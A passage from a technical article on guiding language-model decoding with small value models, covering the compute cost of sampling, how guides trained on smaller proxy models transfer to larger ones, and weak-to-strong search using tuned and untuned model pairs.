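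Q♯ filters out questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, which lowers the break-even point. If a fraction f of the sampled tokens remains after filtering, the condition becomes M > 3EGf. At f = 0.6, the break-even point falls from 15 billion parameters to 9 billion.

### A worked example on MATH

Zhou and colleagues train on 90% of the original MATH training set, or about 6,750 questions. Sampling 16 answers per question gives 108,000 answers per round. If the average answer has 400 tokens, which is reasonable for short worked solutions, each round produces 43.2 million tokens. The table lists the operations for two rounds, in units of 10¹⁸. To keep the example simple, we assume that all the answers pass the filter and leave out the small amount of computation needed to read the questions.

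| Step | 8B base | 70B base |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: sampling from the base model | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Round 1: training the guide | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Round 2: running the base model | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Round 2: scoring candidates with the guide | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Round 2: training a new guide on both rounds | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6.1 | 16.8 |

The second round takes more compute than the first. The guide has to score 20 candidates for each guided token, and half of the tokens in the round are guided. Training also takes twice as long because the new guide is trained from scratch on twice as much data. The base model accounts for 23% of the total operations when it has eight billion parameters and 72% when it has 70 billion.

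Operation counts understate how long sampling takes. A model can process a whole training answer at once, but it has to generate a new answer one token at a time, and the processor often spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Suppose a GPU achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training and 10¹⁴ in sampling. The two rounds then take about 9 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 39 for the 70B model, or about $27 and $116 at $3 per GPU-hour. The break-even point for a one-billion-parameter guide drops from 15 billion parameters to just under 4 billion when measured in GPU time instead of operations.

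Through an API, the first round would cost $43 at $1 per million output tokens and $432 at $10. Sampling short answers can cost very little. At the lower price, the 8,000 GPT-3.5 responses that Han and colleagues used would cost 80 cents if each had 100 tokens.

A guided second round is far more expensive through an API because the program has to send a new request for every guided token, and each request includes the question and everything written so far. With 100-token questions and switching positions spread evenly over 400-token answers, each answer requires about 47,000 input tokens on average, or five billion for the round. At 25 cents per million, that costs about $1,260, roughly 30 times as much as the first round. Discounts for repeated input or less frequent use of the guide would reduce the bill.

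Liu and colleagues tested that last option in their own sampling, applying the guide only at every second or fourth token and letting the base model choose the tokens in between. On summaries, scoring every token took 2.7 times as long as scoring every fourth token, and on dialogue it took 4.4 times as long. The less frequent guidance gave similar or better rewards at the same KL divergence, so it looks like a faster way to collect a second round. Through an API, guiding every fourth token would cut the number of requests, and most of the repeated input, to about a quarter.

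### Is it cheaper than retraining the large model?

Reinforcement learning also needs fresh samples, and it has to update the large model. One pass over the samples takes 8M operations per token, 2M for sampling and 6M for training, not counting a reference model or a value function. A round of guide training takes 2M + 6GE, which is less whenever M is larger than GE. For a one-billion-parameter guide trained for five epochs, this means the large model must have more than five billion parameters.

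For the MATH example with a 70-billion-parameter base model, one pass of reinforcement learning takes 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 7.3 × 10¹⁸ for the first round of guide training. The gap is much smaller with an eight-billion-parameter model, at 2.8 × 10¹⁸ against 2.0 × 10¹⁸. Real training runs are often much longer than one pass over 108,000 answers. The Olmo 3.1 run was, though it trained a reasoning model on a much broader and harder set of tasks.

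A guide adds computation to every answer the system produces, which eventually cancels out the saving in training. Scoring 20 candidates with a one-billion-parameter guide takes 40 billion operations per token. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this uses up the saving after about 420 million tokens, or a little over a million 400-token answers. A guide makes most sense for a model with few users per task, or for one whose owner needs many different settings or cannot change the weights. For a single fixed behaviour in a popular product, retraining may take less computation overall.

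A direct measurement is less favourable to guides than the operation counts. *MAVIS* compared guides with PPO on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the source. Sampling and training the two guides took about 19.3 GPU-hours, while PPO took just under 17 for both rewards on the same machine. The guides needed three rounds between them, and some of the sampling used a guide, which is slower. The PPO runs used low-rank adapters, which reduce the resources needed to update a large model. The researchers acknowledge that training their guides may take longer than retraining the model.

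Liu and colleagues report a better result, but their figures appear to leave out sampling. They estimate that each training batch takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for IVR, 4 × 10¹⁵ for DPO, and 0.25 × 10¹⁵ for VAS. The IVR figure is eight times the VAS figure, as it would be if they counted only guide training, with four answers in each of two rounds. The DPO figure is 16 times the VAS figure, which matches two answers and a model eight times as large.

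IVR requires less computation than DPO for training, but more once sampling is included. For each token position in the answers to one prompt, IVR requires 48 billion operations to train the one-billion-parameter guide on eight answers and 128 billion to sample those answers from the eight-billion-parameter base model. The total is 176 billion, excluding the guide's computation during sampling. DPO requires 96 billion for training and 32 billion for sampling two answers, or 128 billion in total. Running DPO's reference model raises this to 160 billion, which is still less than IVR. IVR's better results and adjustable strength may justify the difference, but these figures do not support the claim that it halves the computation.

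### Ways to reduce the number of new samples

The simplest way to reduce sampling is to reuse old answers. In Q♯, first-round answers remain valid in later rounds because the target never changes. If the developer changes the reward, the answers are still valid and need only new scores. *MAVIS* reuses one collection of unguided answers to train the first guide for several rewards. It recommends making that collection large, because sampling is faster without the guide.

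Answers from a guided round are harder to reuse. If the base model finished them, a new reward can still label them correctly, but their guided openings will reflect the old reward. If the guided model wrote them in full, the labels apply to that model, not to the one the new guide will produce. *MAVIS* continues training the previous guide on each new set of answers instead of retraining from scratch on a growing pool, which limits the amount of training but gives up some of the older data.

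The number of rounds matters as much as the number of answers. Liu and colleagues note that training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, while the gains in the published experiments shrink quickly. Q♯ gets most of the benefit from one round. A developer could first measure the guide's error on guided prefixes and run a second round only if that error is clearly higher than on unguided ones.

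Choosing questions more carefully can also save samples. If 40% of the questions in the MATH example have all-right or all-wrong answers, the filter discards about 17 million of the 43 million tokens in a round. A second round could skip the questions that the base model always got right in the first. Skipping the ones it always got wrong is riskier, because a guided opening may make some of them solvable. Stopping early when the first few answers are wrong can also exclude solvable questions. For a question with a 10% success rate, four answers all fail 66% of the time, compared with 19% for sixteen.

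Several completions can also share one opening. Four separate answers, each with 200 guided tokens followed by 200 unguided ones, require sampling 1,600 tokens, while one guided opening with four unguided endings requires 1,000. Sharing the opening gives a less noisy estimate for that prefix but covers fewer prefixes. The better choice probably depends on how much outcomes vary after guidance stops.

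### Long reasoning, agents and new base models

The MATH example is cheap because the answers are short. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trained a guide for long reasoning on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, that is 25 billion tokens, about 580 times as many as one round on MATH. Sampling them would cost $25,000 at $1 per million tokens, or take about 9,700 GPU-hours with a 70-billion-parameter model at the GPU speeds assumed above. Training a one-billion-parameter guide on them for five epochs would take about 520 GPU-hours. The paper recommends sampling from an inexpensive model whose answers are still varied and sometimes correct, such as a smaller model trained to imitate a large reasoning model.

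A second round might also matter most for long answers, since guidance has more tokens over which to change the text. The maths and dialogue experiments above do not test this. Developers working with long reasoning would therefore need the most compute for a second round, without good evidence of how much it would help.

Agent tasks add the time and expense of running the agent's tools. If each attempt takes 20 minutes, 100,000 attempts take more than 33,000 hours of running time, whatever the size of the model, though many can run in parallel. Switching from the guided model to the base model partway through an attempt is straightforward, because the base model continues in the same environment. Sampling several endings from one opening is harder, because the program must restore the environment to its earlier state for each one. Some environments, such as a live website, may not allow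 this.

Training a guide for a new base model requires fresh samples, because samples from the previous model give the wrong target for the new one. If the two models behave similarly, the old guide may still work reasonably well, and a developer can check this with a small set of new completions. A developer who trains a separate guide for every release has to sample again each time, even if the task and the reward stay the same.

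## Guides trained on a smaller model's samples

Sampling from a large base model takes most of the compute in training a guide for it. A developer could instead collect the samples from a smaller language model, here called the proxy model, and then use the guide on the large one. This is sound only if the same continuations lead to better or worse results in both models. In published tests, guides trained this way have worked on larger models for reply length, helpfulness and competition mathematics, though the gain in mathematics nearly disappeared on the largest model tested.

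### Whose success the guide predicts

A guide trained on a proxy model's samples learns the proxy model's chance of success, not the base model's. Suppose a maths problem has two routes to the answer. Route A is a short argument with one difficult step, and route B is a long but routine calculation. Once an answer has committed to a route, the two models finish it correctly at these rates:

| | Route A | Route B |
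|---|---|---|
| Large model | 90% | 70% |
| Small model | 20% | 60% |

The large model chooses each route half the time, so without guidance it solves the problem 80% of the time. NADO's rule multiplies the probability of each route by a success rate. With the large model's rates, the weights are 0.9 and 0.7, so the large model takes route A 56% of the time and its success rate rises to 81.25%. With the small model's rates, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, so the large model takes route A 25% of the time and its success rate falls to 75%.

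The borrowed guide lowers the large model's success rate here, even though its predictions for the small model are exactly right. Stronger guidance lowers it further. Under the plain-value rule at β = 10, the large model takes route B 98% of the time when guided by the small model's rates, and succeeds 70% of the time. Using the large model's own rates would raise its success rate to 88%.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a guide into two parts:

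prediction − V(base) = [prediction − V(proxy)] + [V(proxy) − V(base)],

where V(proxy) and V(base) are the two models' true chances of success from the same prefix. More training data can shrink the first part but not the second. In the example, the second part is −0.7 for route A and −0.1 for route B. If it were −0.7 for both, the guide would be far too pessimistic but would still prefer the right route. The trouble is that the two errors differ by 0.6, which is more than the real gap of 0.2 between the routes.

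Qiao and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch in the opposite direction, on maths problems with pictures. They trained a scorer from an eight-billion-parameter model, then had a weaker two-billion-parameter model complete each prefix 16 times. The scorer's predictions were too high on average, and the bias was larger on a set of problems unlike its training data, though some of that increase may be ordinary training error because the problems were unfamiliar. A guide trained on a weaker model's samples should usually predict values that are too low. The paper's remedy, which gives more weight to the lowest predictions from a group of scorers, would then increase the error.

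### What the two models have to agree on

The effect of a guide on a single choice has a simple formula, if the base model writes the rest unguided:

change in success rate = Cov(w, V) / E[w].

Here w is the factor by which the guide multiplies a candidate's probability, V is the base model's success rate after that candidate, and the averages use the base model's probabilities. The covariance is positive when candidates with higher V tend to get larger factors. With the small model's rates in the example, the covariance is −0.02 and the average factor is 0.4, which gives the loss of five points.

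If the guide ranks the candidates in the same order as the base model's success rates, the covariance cannot be negative. Steering then does no harm at that choice, however wrong the guide's predicted rates are. This basic condition for transfer is stricter than necessary, because a guide can still help on average if it misplaces improbable candidates or swaps two that are almost equally good.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for whole tasks. A language model, the agent, works through a task in several steps. At each step it proposes several actions, and a second model picks one. An action's advantage is how much it raises or lowers the agent's chance of success if the agent carries on alone afterwards. Guidance does not reduce the overall success rate if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least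 zero over the situations the guided agent reaches. The proof holds regardless of where the second model's preferences came from.

In these experiments, the selector was a general-purpose language model with no special training, and it improved accuracy on long computer-terminal tasks by 5% to 10%. So a selector can help without having learned the agent's success rates. But the selectors were more capable than the agents they guided, so the experiments did not test small guides.

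A developer cannot check the condition with proxy samples alone, because the advantage depends on how the base model would continue. The developer needs at least some completions from the base model to find out whether a borrowed guide is safe to use.

How the scores are used also matters. Blockwise search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about best-of-N and beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once. Reweighting also uses the sizes of the scores. An error that is the same for every candidate has no effect under the plain-value rule, and NADO's rule is unaffected if the proxy model's values are all too low by the same factor.

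Other errors change how strongly the guide steers. Suppose the large model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, and succeeds 90% of the time after the first and 80% after the second. The small model's success rates are in the same order, but are only 9% and 1%. With the small model's rates, NADO's rule gives the first token odds of nine to one, when the correct odds are 1.125 to one. The success rate is higher, at 89% instead of 85%, but the KL divergence from the base model is 0.37 instead of 0.002. A developer might accept that for one token, but repeated over a long answer it would move the text a long way from the base model's.

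### Why length might transfer better than correctness

Guides for visible properties, such as length or tone, probably transfer to a larger model better than guides for the correctness of hard reasoning. For example, an insult makes a reply rude whichever model writes the rest. Larger models may write longer or more polite replies in general, but a shift that affects every candidate equally does not change their order.

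Correctness is different because the benefit of a continuation depends on the skill of the model that has to finish it. A small model succeeds more often when it avoids difficult steps, so a guide trained on its results may steer a stronger model away from approaches that the stronger model could finish. On the hardest problems, where the large model may most need help, the small model fails whatever it does, so its samples don't show which approach is better.

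The conjecture would be easy to test by training two guides on the same proxy model, one for tone and one for correctness, and using both on the same larger model. The available experiments offer a less controlled comparison because they come from different groups and use different models and search methods.

### Controlled Decoding on larger PaLM models

Mudgal and colleagues wanted to know how often a company that keeps updating its base model would have to retrain its guide. They trained guides with CD-Q, the version of their method that learns from its own later predictions, using PaLM 2-XXS as the base model. Each guide was a fine-tuned PaLM 2-XXS. They then replaced the base model with a larger one from the same family, without retraining the guide.

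The new base model was PaLM 2-S for reply length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue. In both cases, the guide trained on the smaller model's samples gave about the same balance between reward and KL divergence as best-of-N, the strongest of the other methods. Including retrained models in this comparison would have required another training run, since their improvements are stored in the smaller model's weights.

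The length result is easier to interpret because the guide had also matched best-of-N on its original base model. The dialogue guide had done worse than best-of-N there, so it is odd that it caught up on a model whose samples it was not trained on. Perhaps best-of-N gained less on the larger model. Mudgal and colleagues did not train a guide on the larger models' own samples for comparison, so the results don't show how much performance was lost in the transfer. Google has not published parameter counts for the PaLM 2 models, so the results also can't be related to how much larger the new models were.

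A third test, the DPO experiment described earlier, changed the base model's training but kept its size. The helpfulness guide still worked on the tuned model's outputs, although it was not trained on them. With eight chunks at a time, the total KL divergence was about 5, half from DPO and half from the guided search. The test shows that a guide can keep working after a routine update. Tuning with DPO is a smaller change than moving to a larger model, though, since it probably affects a model's style more than its abilities.

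These tests support the first half of the conjecture, because length transferred well and so did a dialogue reward that depends partly on tone. None of the tests includes a task on which a small model's lack of skill would change how the candidates rank.

### Value-Guided Search on competition maths

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* provides that harder test. Its base models are Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. They write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

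The researchers built the training set as follows:

1. They started with about 50,000 maths problems whose answers a program could check.
2. For each problem, they sampled 14 opening traces from models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.
3. They cut each trace at four random positions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a completion from each one.
4. They labelled each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished.
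5. They removed the problems on which all 56 completions had failed.

The last step removed about a tenth of the problems, some because they were faulty and others because they were too hard for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This left 2.5 million examples on 45,000 problems, or more than 30 billion tokens. The guide, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, learned to predict the label from partial completions. Larger models wrote some of these completions, but every label describes the smallest model's chance of finishing.

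During generation, the search keeps several partial answers and extends each one with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens. The guide picks the better block. The search then chooses the final answer by a vote among the finished answers, weighted by the guide's scores. Because the guide scores only once per block, it adds less than 1% to the compute of generation.

The baseline is majority voting, which samples the same number of answers and picks the most common one. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions.

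| Guided model | Answers sampled | Majority voting | Guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

The guide helped the 7B model as much as it helped the smaller model whose samples it was trained on, and it was ahead on all four competitions. This is good evidence that what a guide learns about correctness can transfer between models that differ nearly fivefold in size. So the conjecture is wrong if it means that guides for reasoning never transfer.

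With the 14B model, the gain shrank to 1.4 points. Guided search scored higher on three competitions but lower on AIME 2025 (59.6% against 67.0%). The overall gain amounts to fewer than two of the 120 problems and could easily be chance. Guidance removed 10% of the errors left by majority voting on the 1.5B model and 12% on the 7B model, but only 3% on the 14B model, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the drop.

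One possible explanation is that the number of sampled answers fell from 256 to 64 as the models grew. The paper suggests that the 14B model's reasoning may also have become too different from the 1.5B model's reasoning in the training data, and it recommends training new guides on completions from similarly capable models. But the training prefixes included text from the 14B and 32B models, so unfamiliar text may not be the whole problem. Another possible explanation, as in the two-route example, is that the guide predicts what a 1.5B model could finish, which becomes a less reliable sign of what a 14B model could finish. Training a second guide on 14B completions of the same prefixes would separate this explanation from the effect of unfamiliar text.

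The gains also combine two uses of the guide: choosing blocks during the search and weighting the votes among finished answers. For the 1.5B model, weighting the votes by the guide's scores alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 43.2%, and choosing blocks added another 2.5 points. A guide trained on a smaller model's samples doesn't have this mismatch when it weights the votes, because the value of a finished answer doesn't depend on which model would continue it. The main results for the larger models don't separate the two effects, so some of the 7B model's 5.9-point gain may come from judging finished answers, which is a weaker form of transfer than predicting how the larger model will continue.

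In the same experiments, two existing 7B scorers, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, transferred poorly to the 1.5B reasoning model. Both were trained on ordinary step-by-step solutions, and guiding the model with them gave accuracies of 41.6% and 40.2%, barely above majority voting. The smaller guide reached 45.7%, presumably because its training text resembled the text it had to score. It also improved a version of the 1.5B model retrained with PPO, which agrees with Controlled Decoding's DPO result.

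### Agents and question answering

Tests on agents have mostly found some transfer, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter guide mainly on attempts by Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The tasks were online shopping and answering questions that require several searches. They then used the guide to choose actions for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo, and reported that it generalised to these agents. Each test set had only 100 questions, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

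The training method may have helped. The guide learned from pairs of actions taken from the same point in a task, one better and one worse, rather than learning to predict success rates. This teaches it to rank the candidates, which is what transfer requires, without teaching it Phi-3-mini's overall level of ability. But the ranking still comes from Phi-3-mini's results, so a case like the two-route example would mislead this guide too.

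*Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) used a guide trained only on samples from Llama 3.1 8B to choose searches for GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 76.8% to 78.1%. The paper concludes that good searching follows patterns that do not depend on the model. The 1.3-point gain is consistent with this conclusion but too small to establish it.

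In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tested transfer over a wider range of models. Their four-billion-parameter critic writes advice into the agent's context instead of scoring its options, so it is not a guide in the sense used here. But it was trained in a similar way, and was rewarded when a frozen Qwen3-4B model succeeded after reading its advice. Polezhaev and colleagues then gave the same critic to three models it had not trained with. The table shows the gain in percentage points on questions that require several facts, with a separate critic for each column.

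| Model receiving advice | Passages supplied | Searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 25.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.4 | 6.2 |

With supplied passages, the other models kept a third to a half of the original gain, but with Wikipedia search, two of them gained almost nothing. On a new task that requires web search, the critic trained with supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%, a loss not much larger than its standard error. The critic trained on Wikipedia searches left the rate about the same, at 49.8%.

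Kimi K3's gains may overstate how much the critic improved its reasoning. Without a critic, it solved fewer of the questions with supplied passages than Qwen3.8-27B did, which suggests that something about the set-up, perhaps the 8,192-token context limit, limited its performance. Advice that helped it cope with the set-up could therefore raise its results without much improving its reasoning. A model can also ignore a critic's bad advice more easily than a guide's bad score, because the sampler applies the score regardless of what the model would otherwise have generated. These results are therefore encouraging for small critics in general but only indirect evidence for guides.

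These results fit a weaker form of the conjecture, in which guides for correctness transfer to somewhat stronger models but become less useful as the gap in ability grows. The main evidence is the maths results, which come from one guide and three models of the same family.

### Correcting the guide with a few base-model samples

A developer could train the guide first on a large set of samples from the smaller model, which take less compute to generate, and then on a small set of completions from the base model. The first stage would teach the guide to understand the task, so the second would only have to teach it where the two models differ.

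The second stage might take fairly little compute. Suppose it uses 1,000 prefixes, each from halfway through an answer, and the base model completes each one 16 times. That is 16,000 half-answers, or about 7% of the tokens in one round of the earlier MATH example. The guide could learn from many such prefixes that the large model handles difficult steps well, but 16 completions are too few to compare two individual prefixes reliably. Even 30 completions each of routes A and B in the example give a standard error of ten points on a gap of 20.

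Two papers have measured a correction of this kind. Park and colleagues took existing scorers for maths reasoning, replaced the final layer and trained only that layer on completions from the model to be scored. The original scores were too high, especially for weaker models and harder problems, and the correction greatly reduced the error. A simpler method, rescaling all the scores with a single number, was not adequate. It also could not have fixed the two-route example, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A new final layer can change the order because it uses the scorer's internal representation of the text as well as the old score.

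Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (*Distributional Process Reward Models*, 2026) applied a different statistical correction for each of six models with one to eight billion parameters. The corrections made predicted success rates substantially more accurate, but only for scorers whose rankings were already reliable. Using the corrected scores to decide how many answers to sample also generally improved best-of-N accuracy. The main scorer had seven billion parameters, about as many as the largest models it scored.

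Neither paper tests the case that would save the most money: training a guide on a small proxy model's samples, correcting it with completions from a much larger base model, and then using it to steer that larger model. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. It would need to compare the uncorrected guide, guides corrected with increasing numbers of base-model completions, and a guide trained only on base-model samples. The comparison should use the steered model's reward, because a correction can make predicted success rates much more accurate without changing which candidate the guide ranks highest.

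CD-Q offers another way to combine the two models, because its training answers can come from any source. A developer could have the proxy model write the answers and use the large model's next-token probabilities in the training target. In principle, the guide would then learn the large model's values. The large model would only have to read the answers, which is much faster than writing them because it can process all the tokens at once. But the guide would be estimating the large model's success from answers that the small model wrote. If those never include a successful finish to route A, the guide has to extrapolate how often the large model would produce one. Mudgal and colleagues did not try this in their transfer tests, where the guide kept the values it had learned from PaLM 2-XXS.

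A more ambitious idea is to give the guide information about the model it is steering. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a value model that takes a list of problems, with a record of which ones a given model solved, and predicts that model's chance of solving a new problem without being retrained. At the start of training runs on three language models, V0 separated the problems they would solve from those they would fail with a score of 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for an ordinary value model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A guide that could do this could serve many base models, each described by a few hundred past results. So far V0 predicts success only from the prompt, and steering would require the same prediction for half-written answers.

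## Guides that are themselves small language models

Training a value model requires scored samples from the base model or a proxy. Other methods need none, because a small language model tuned on human preferences already contains a value function. These methods can score any unfinished answer by comparing the probabilities the small model assigns before and after tuning. In tests from 2024, seven-billion-parameter models that beat GPT-4 Turbo only about one time in ten improved the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model. But the scores reflect how well the small model would be likely to complete the answer, and they can make a large model worse at things it already does well.

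### The value inside a pair of models

Suppose a developer tunes a small model on the KL-penalised objective and reaches the exact solution. As shown earlier, tuning then changes the probability of each token by a factor that depends on V, the soft value:

tuned(token | prefix) = untuned(token | prefix) · exp([V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)]/η).

Taking logarithms gives

η ln[tuned(token | prefix)/untuned(token | prefix)] = V(prefix + token) − V(prefix).

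Now add up this equation over all the tokens written so far. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

η ln[tuned(text so far | prompt)/untuned(text so far | prompt)] = V(prefix) − V(prompt).

The left side is the log-ratio of the two models. The value of the prompt is the same for every candidate answer, so ranking prefixes by log-ratio gives the same order as ranking them by soft value. For a finished answer, V is the reward.

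In the earlier example, two equally likely tokens have success rates of 90% and 50%. At η = 0.1, exact tuning moves their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.64 and 0.36. Applying the formula to these probabilities alone gives a soft value for the first token that is 0.025 above the value before the choice, and one for the second that is 0.034 below it. Rollouts from the untuned model would give the same two differences.

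Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the group behind Q♯) derive this result in *Weak-to-Strong Search* and credit the theory behind it to Rafailov and colleagues. The algebra holds for any pair of tuned and untuned models, even though real tuning never reaches the exact solution, because the tuned model is the exact solution for the reward that the pair defines, which is η times their log-ratio on finished answers. This requires the untuned model to give some probability to everything the tuned one can write. Whether the implied reward matches what people want remains an open question. DPO trains for this match directly, by raising the log-ratio of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

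The log-ratio also exactly satisfies a consistency condition that trained guides only approximate. The untuned model's average of exp(V/η) one token later equals exp(V/η) now, because the tuned model's probabilities add up to one. In the bound of Meng and colleagues, this kind of consistency keeps errors from growing with length. However, a pair of tuned and untuned models gives the soft value only for the η used in tuning. Raising the ratio to a higher power steers more strongly but does not, in general, give the exact solution for a smaller η.

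### Whose value it is

In this derivation, the untuned small model writes the rest of the answer. Using the log-ratio on a large model assumes that the same prefixes are promising for both models. In the two-route example, a small model tuned for correct answers would learn to take the routine calculation, and its log-ratio would push the large model toward that calculation too. Scores for finished answers do not have this problem.

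In *W2S-AlignTree*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to prove that the ranking transfers from the small models to the large ones. They assume that the small tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to the large tuned model's probability raised to some power α, and that the same relation, with the same α, holds between the untuned models. The small pair's log-ratio of tuned to untuned probability is then α times the large pair's, plus a constant, so both pairs rank all answers in the same order.

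The algebra is correct, but the assumptions nearly assume the conclusion because they make the small model a flattened or sharpened copy of the large one, with no differences in skill. The proof also covers only finished answers. A prefix's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that begin with it, and a sum of powers does not generally equal the power of the sum, so the ranking of prefixes can still differ unless α = 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a small pair's ranking of unfinished text transfers.

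### Weak-to-strong search

The most direct use of the log-ratio is in a version of blockwise search that keeps several partial answers instead of one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues call it chunk-level beam search:

1. The search starts with W copies of the prompt.
2. The base model writes K continuations of L tokens for each partial answer, giving W × K candidates.
3. The tuned and untuned small models each compute the probability of every candidate, from the start of the answer to the end of the new chunk.
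4. The program keeps the W candidates with the highest log-ratios.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until all W answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

Like other forms of blockwise search, this method works through an API and across different vocabularies.

The first experiments used a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each. A separate reward model labelled pairs of film reviews and pairs of Reddit summaries, and the researchers tuned GPT-2 on these labels with DPO. They used the pair of models to steer models of up to eight billion parameters, with W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5. On summaries, the search beat the other decoding methods and did nearly as well as tuning the large models directly.

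Ding and colleagues repeated this experiment with the same search settings and their own GPT-2 pair. The table shows average scores from the reward models.

| Base model | Reviews, unguided | Reviews, guided | Summaries, unguided | Summaries, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1.51 | 4.35 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.05 | 4.48 | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.25 | 4.53 | 1.57 | 1.89 |
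| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.26 | 4.36 | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.85 | 4.52 | 2.14 | 1.33 |

The tuned GPT-2 scored 4.09 on reviews and 0.12 on summaries when it wrote the text itself. Its summaries were far worse than those of Llama 3 8B, a model about 65 times its size, yet guidance from the GPT-2 pair still improved Llama's summary score. However, the two models with the best unguided summaries in the table both got worse under guidance. A good summary of a long post is harder for GPT-2 to judge than a positive tone, which it can easily recognise in any model's text.

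### Steering chat models with public pairs

A harder test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues used two public pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, without any further training. Each pair consists of a DPO-tuned model and the version before DPO. On their own, the tuned models had win rates of 13.2% and 9.5%.

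| Base model | Unguided | Best-of-N, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 19.8% |

The search improved every model with both pairs. With the Zephyr pair, Llama 3 70B rose from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 from 16.0% to 20.1%. The Tulu result is more surprising because DPO had barely changed that model's own win rate (from 9.0% to 9.5%). The difference between two small models can evidently guide another model usefully even when neither is good at the task.

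Much of the gain came from choosing among several answers, which best-of-N also does. With the same Zephyr pair and number of samples, best-of-N achieved 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained on Llama 3 70B and 3.6 of the 4.1 points gained on GPT-3.5. A win rate near 35% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, though comparisons between methods are more precise because they share the same prompts. The paper reports that the search significantly outperformed best-of-N on GPT-3.5, but the differences were only 0.5 and 1.2 points. The search used 100-token chunks there because the interface had to reprocess the whole text for every new chunk. Long chunks make the search more like best-of-N.

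These gains also take a lot of computation. With W = 2 and K = 2, the 70-billion-parameter models generate four tokens for each one in the final output, and two seven-billion-parameter models process all four. Counting one unit per billion parameters, this comes to 4 × (70 + 14) = 336 units per output token, or 4.8 times as much as plain decoding. For Llama 3 8B, with W = 4 and K = 4, it takes 44 times as much.

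These models all date from 2023 and 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. The results show that a weak pair could improve a stronger model of its time, but not that the same pairs would help a current model.

### Tokens or chunks

The log-ratio can also change token probabilities directly:

steered(token | prefix) ∝ base(token | prefix) · [tuned(token | prefix)/untuned(token | prefix)]^β.

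Mitchell and colleagues introduced this rule in 2023 as emulated fine-tuning. If the base model is the untuned small model and β = 1, the rule reproduces the tuned small model exactly. With a larger base model, it applies the changes that tuning made to the small model.

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines this rule with a trained value model. The log-ratio adjusts each token's probability as the base model writes a chunk, and the value model then ranks the finished chunks. The value model learns to predict a response's final reward from each prefix, as in Controlled Decoding, but it trains on an existing preference dataset instead of the base model's samples. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the Tulu pair.

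| Base model | Unguided | Log-ratio on tokens | Log-ratio on chunks | Trained value on chunks | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.0% | 10.1% | 12.0% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.9% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
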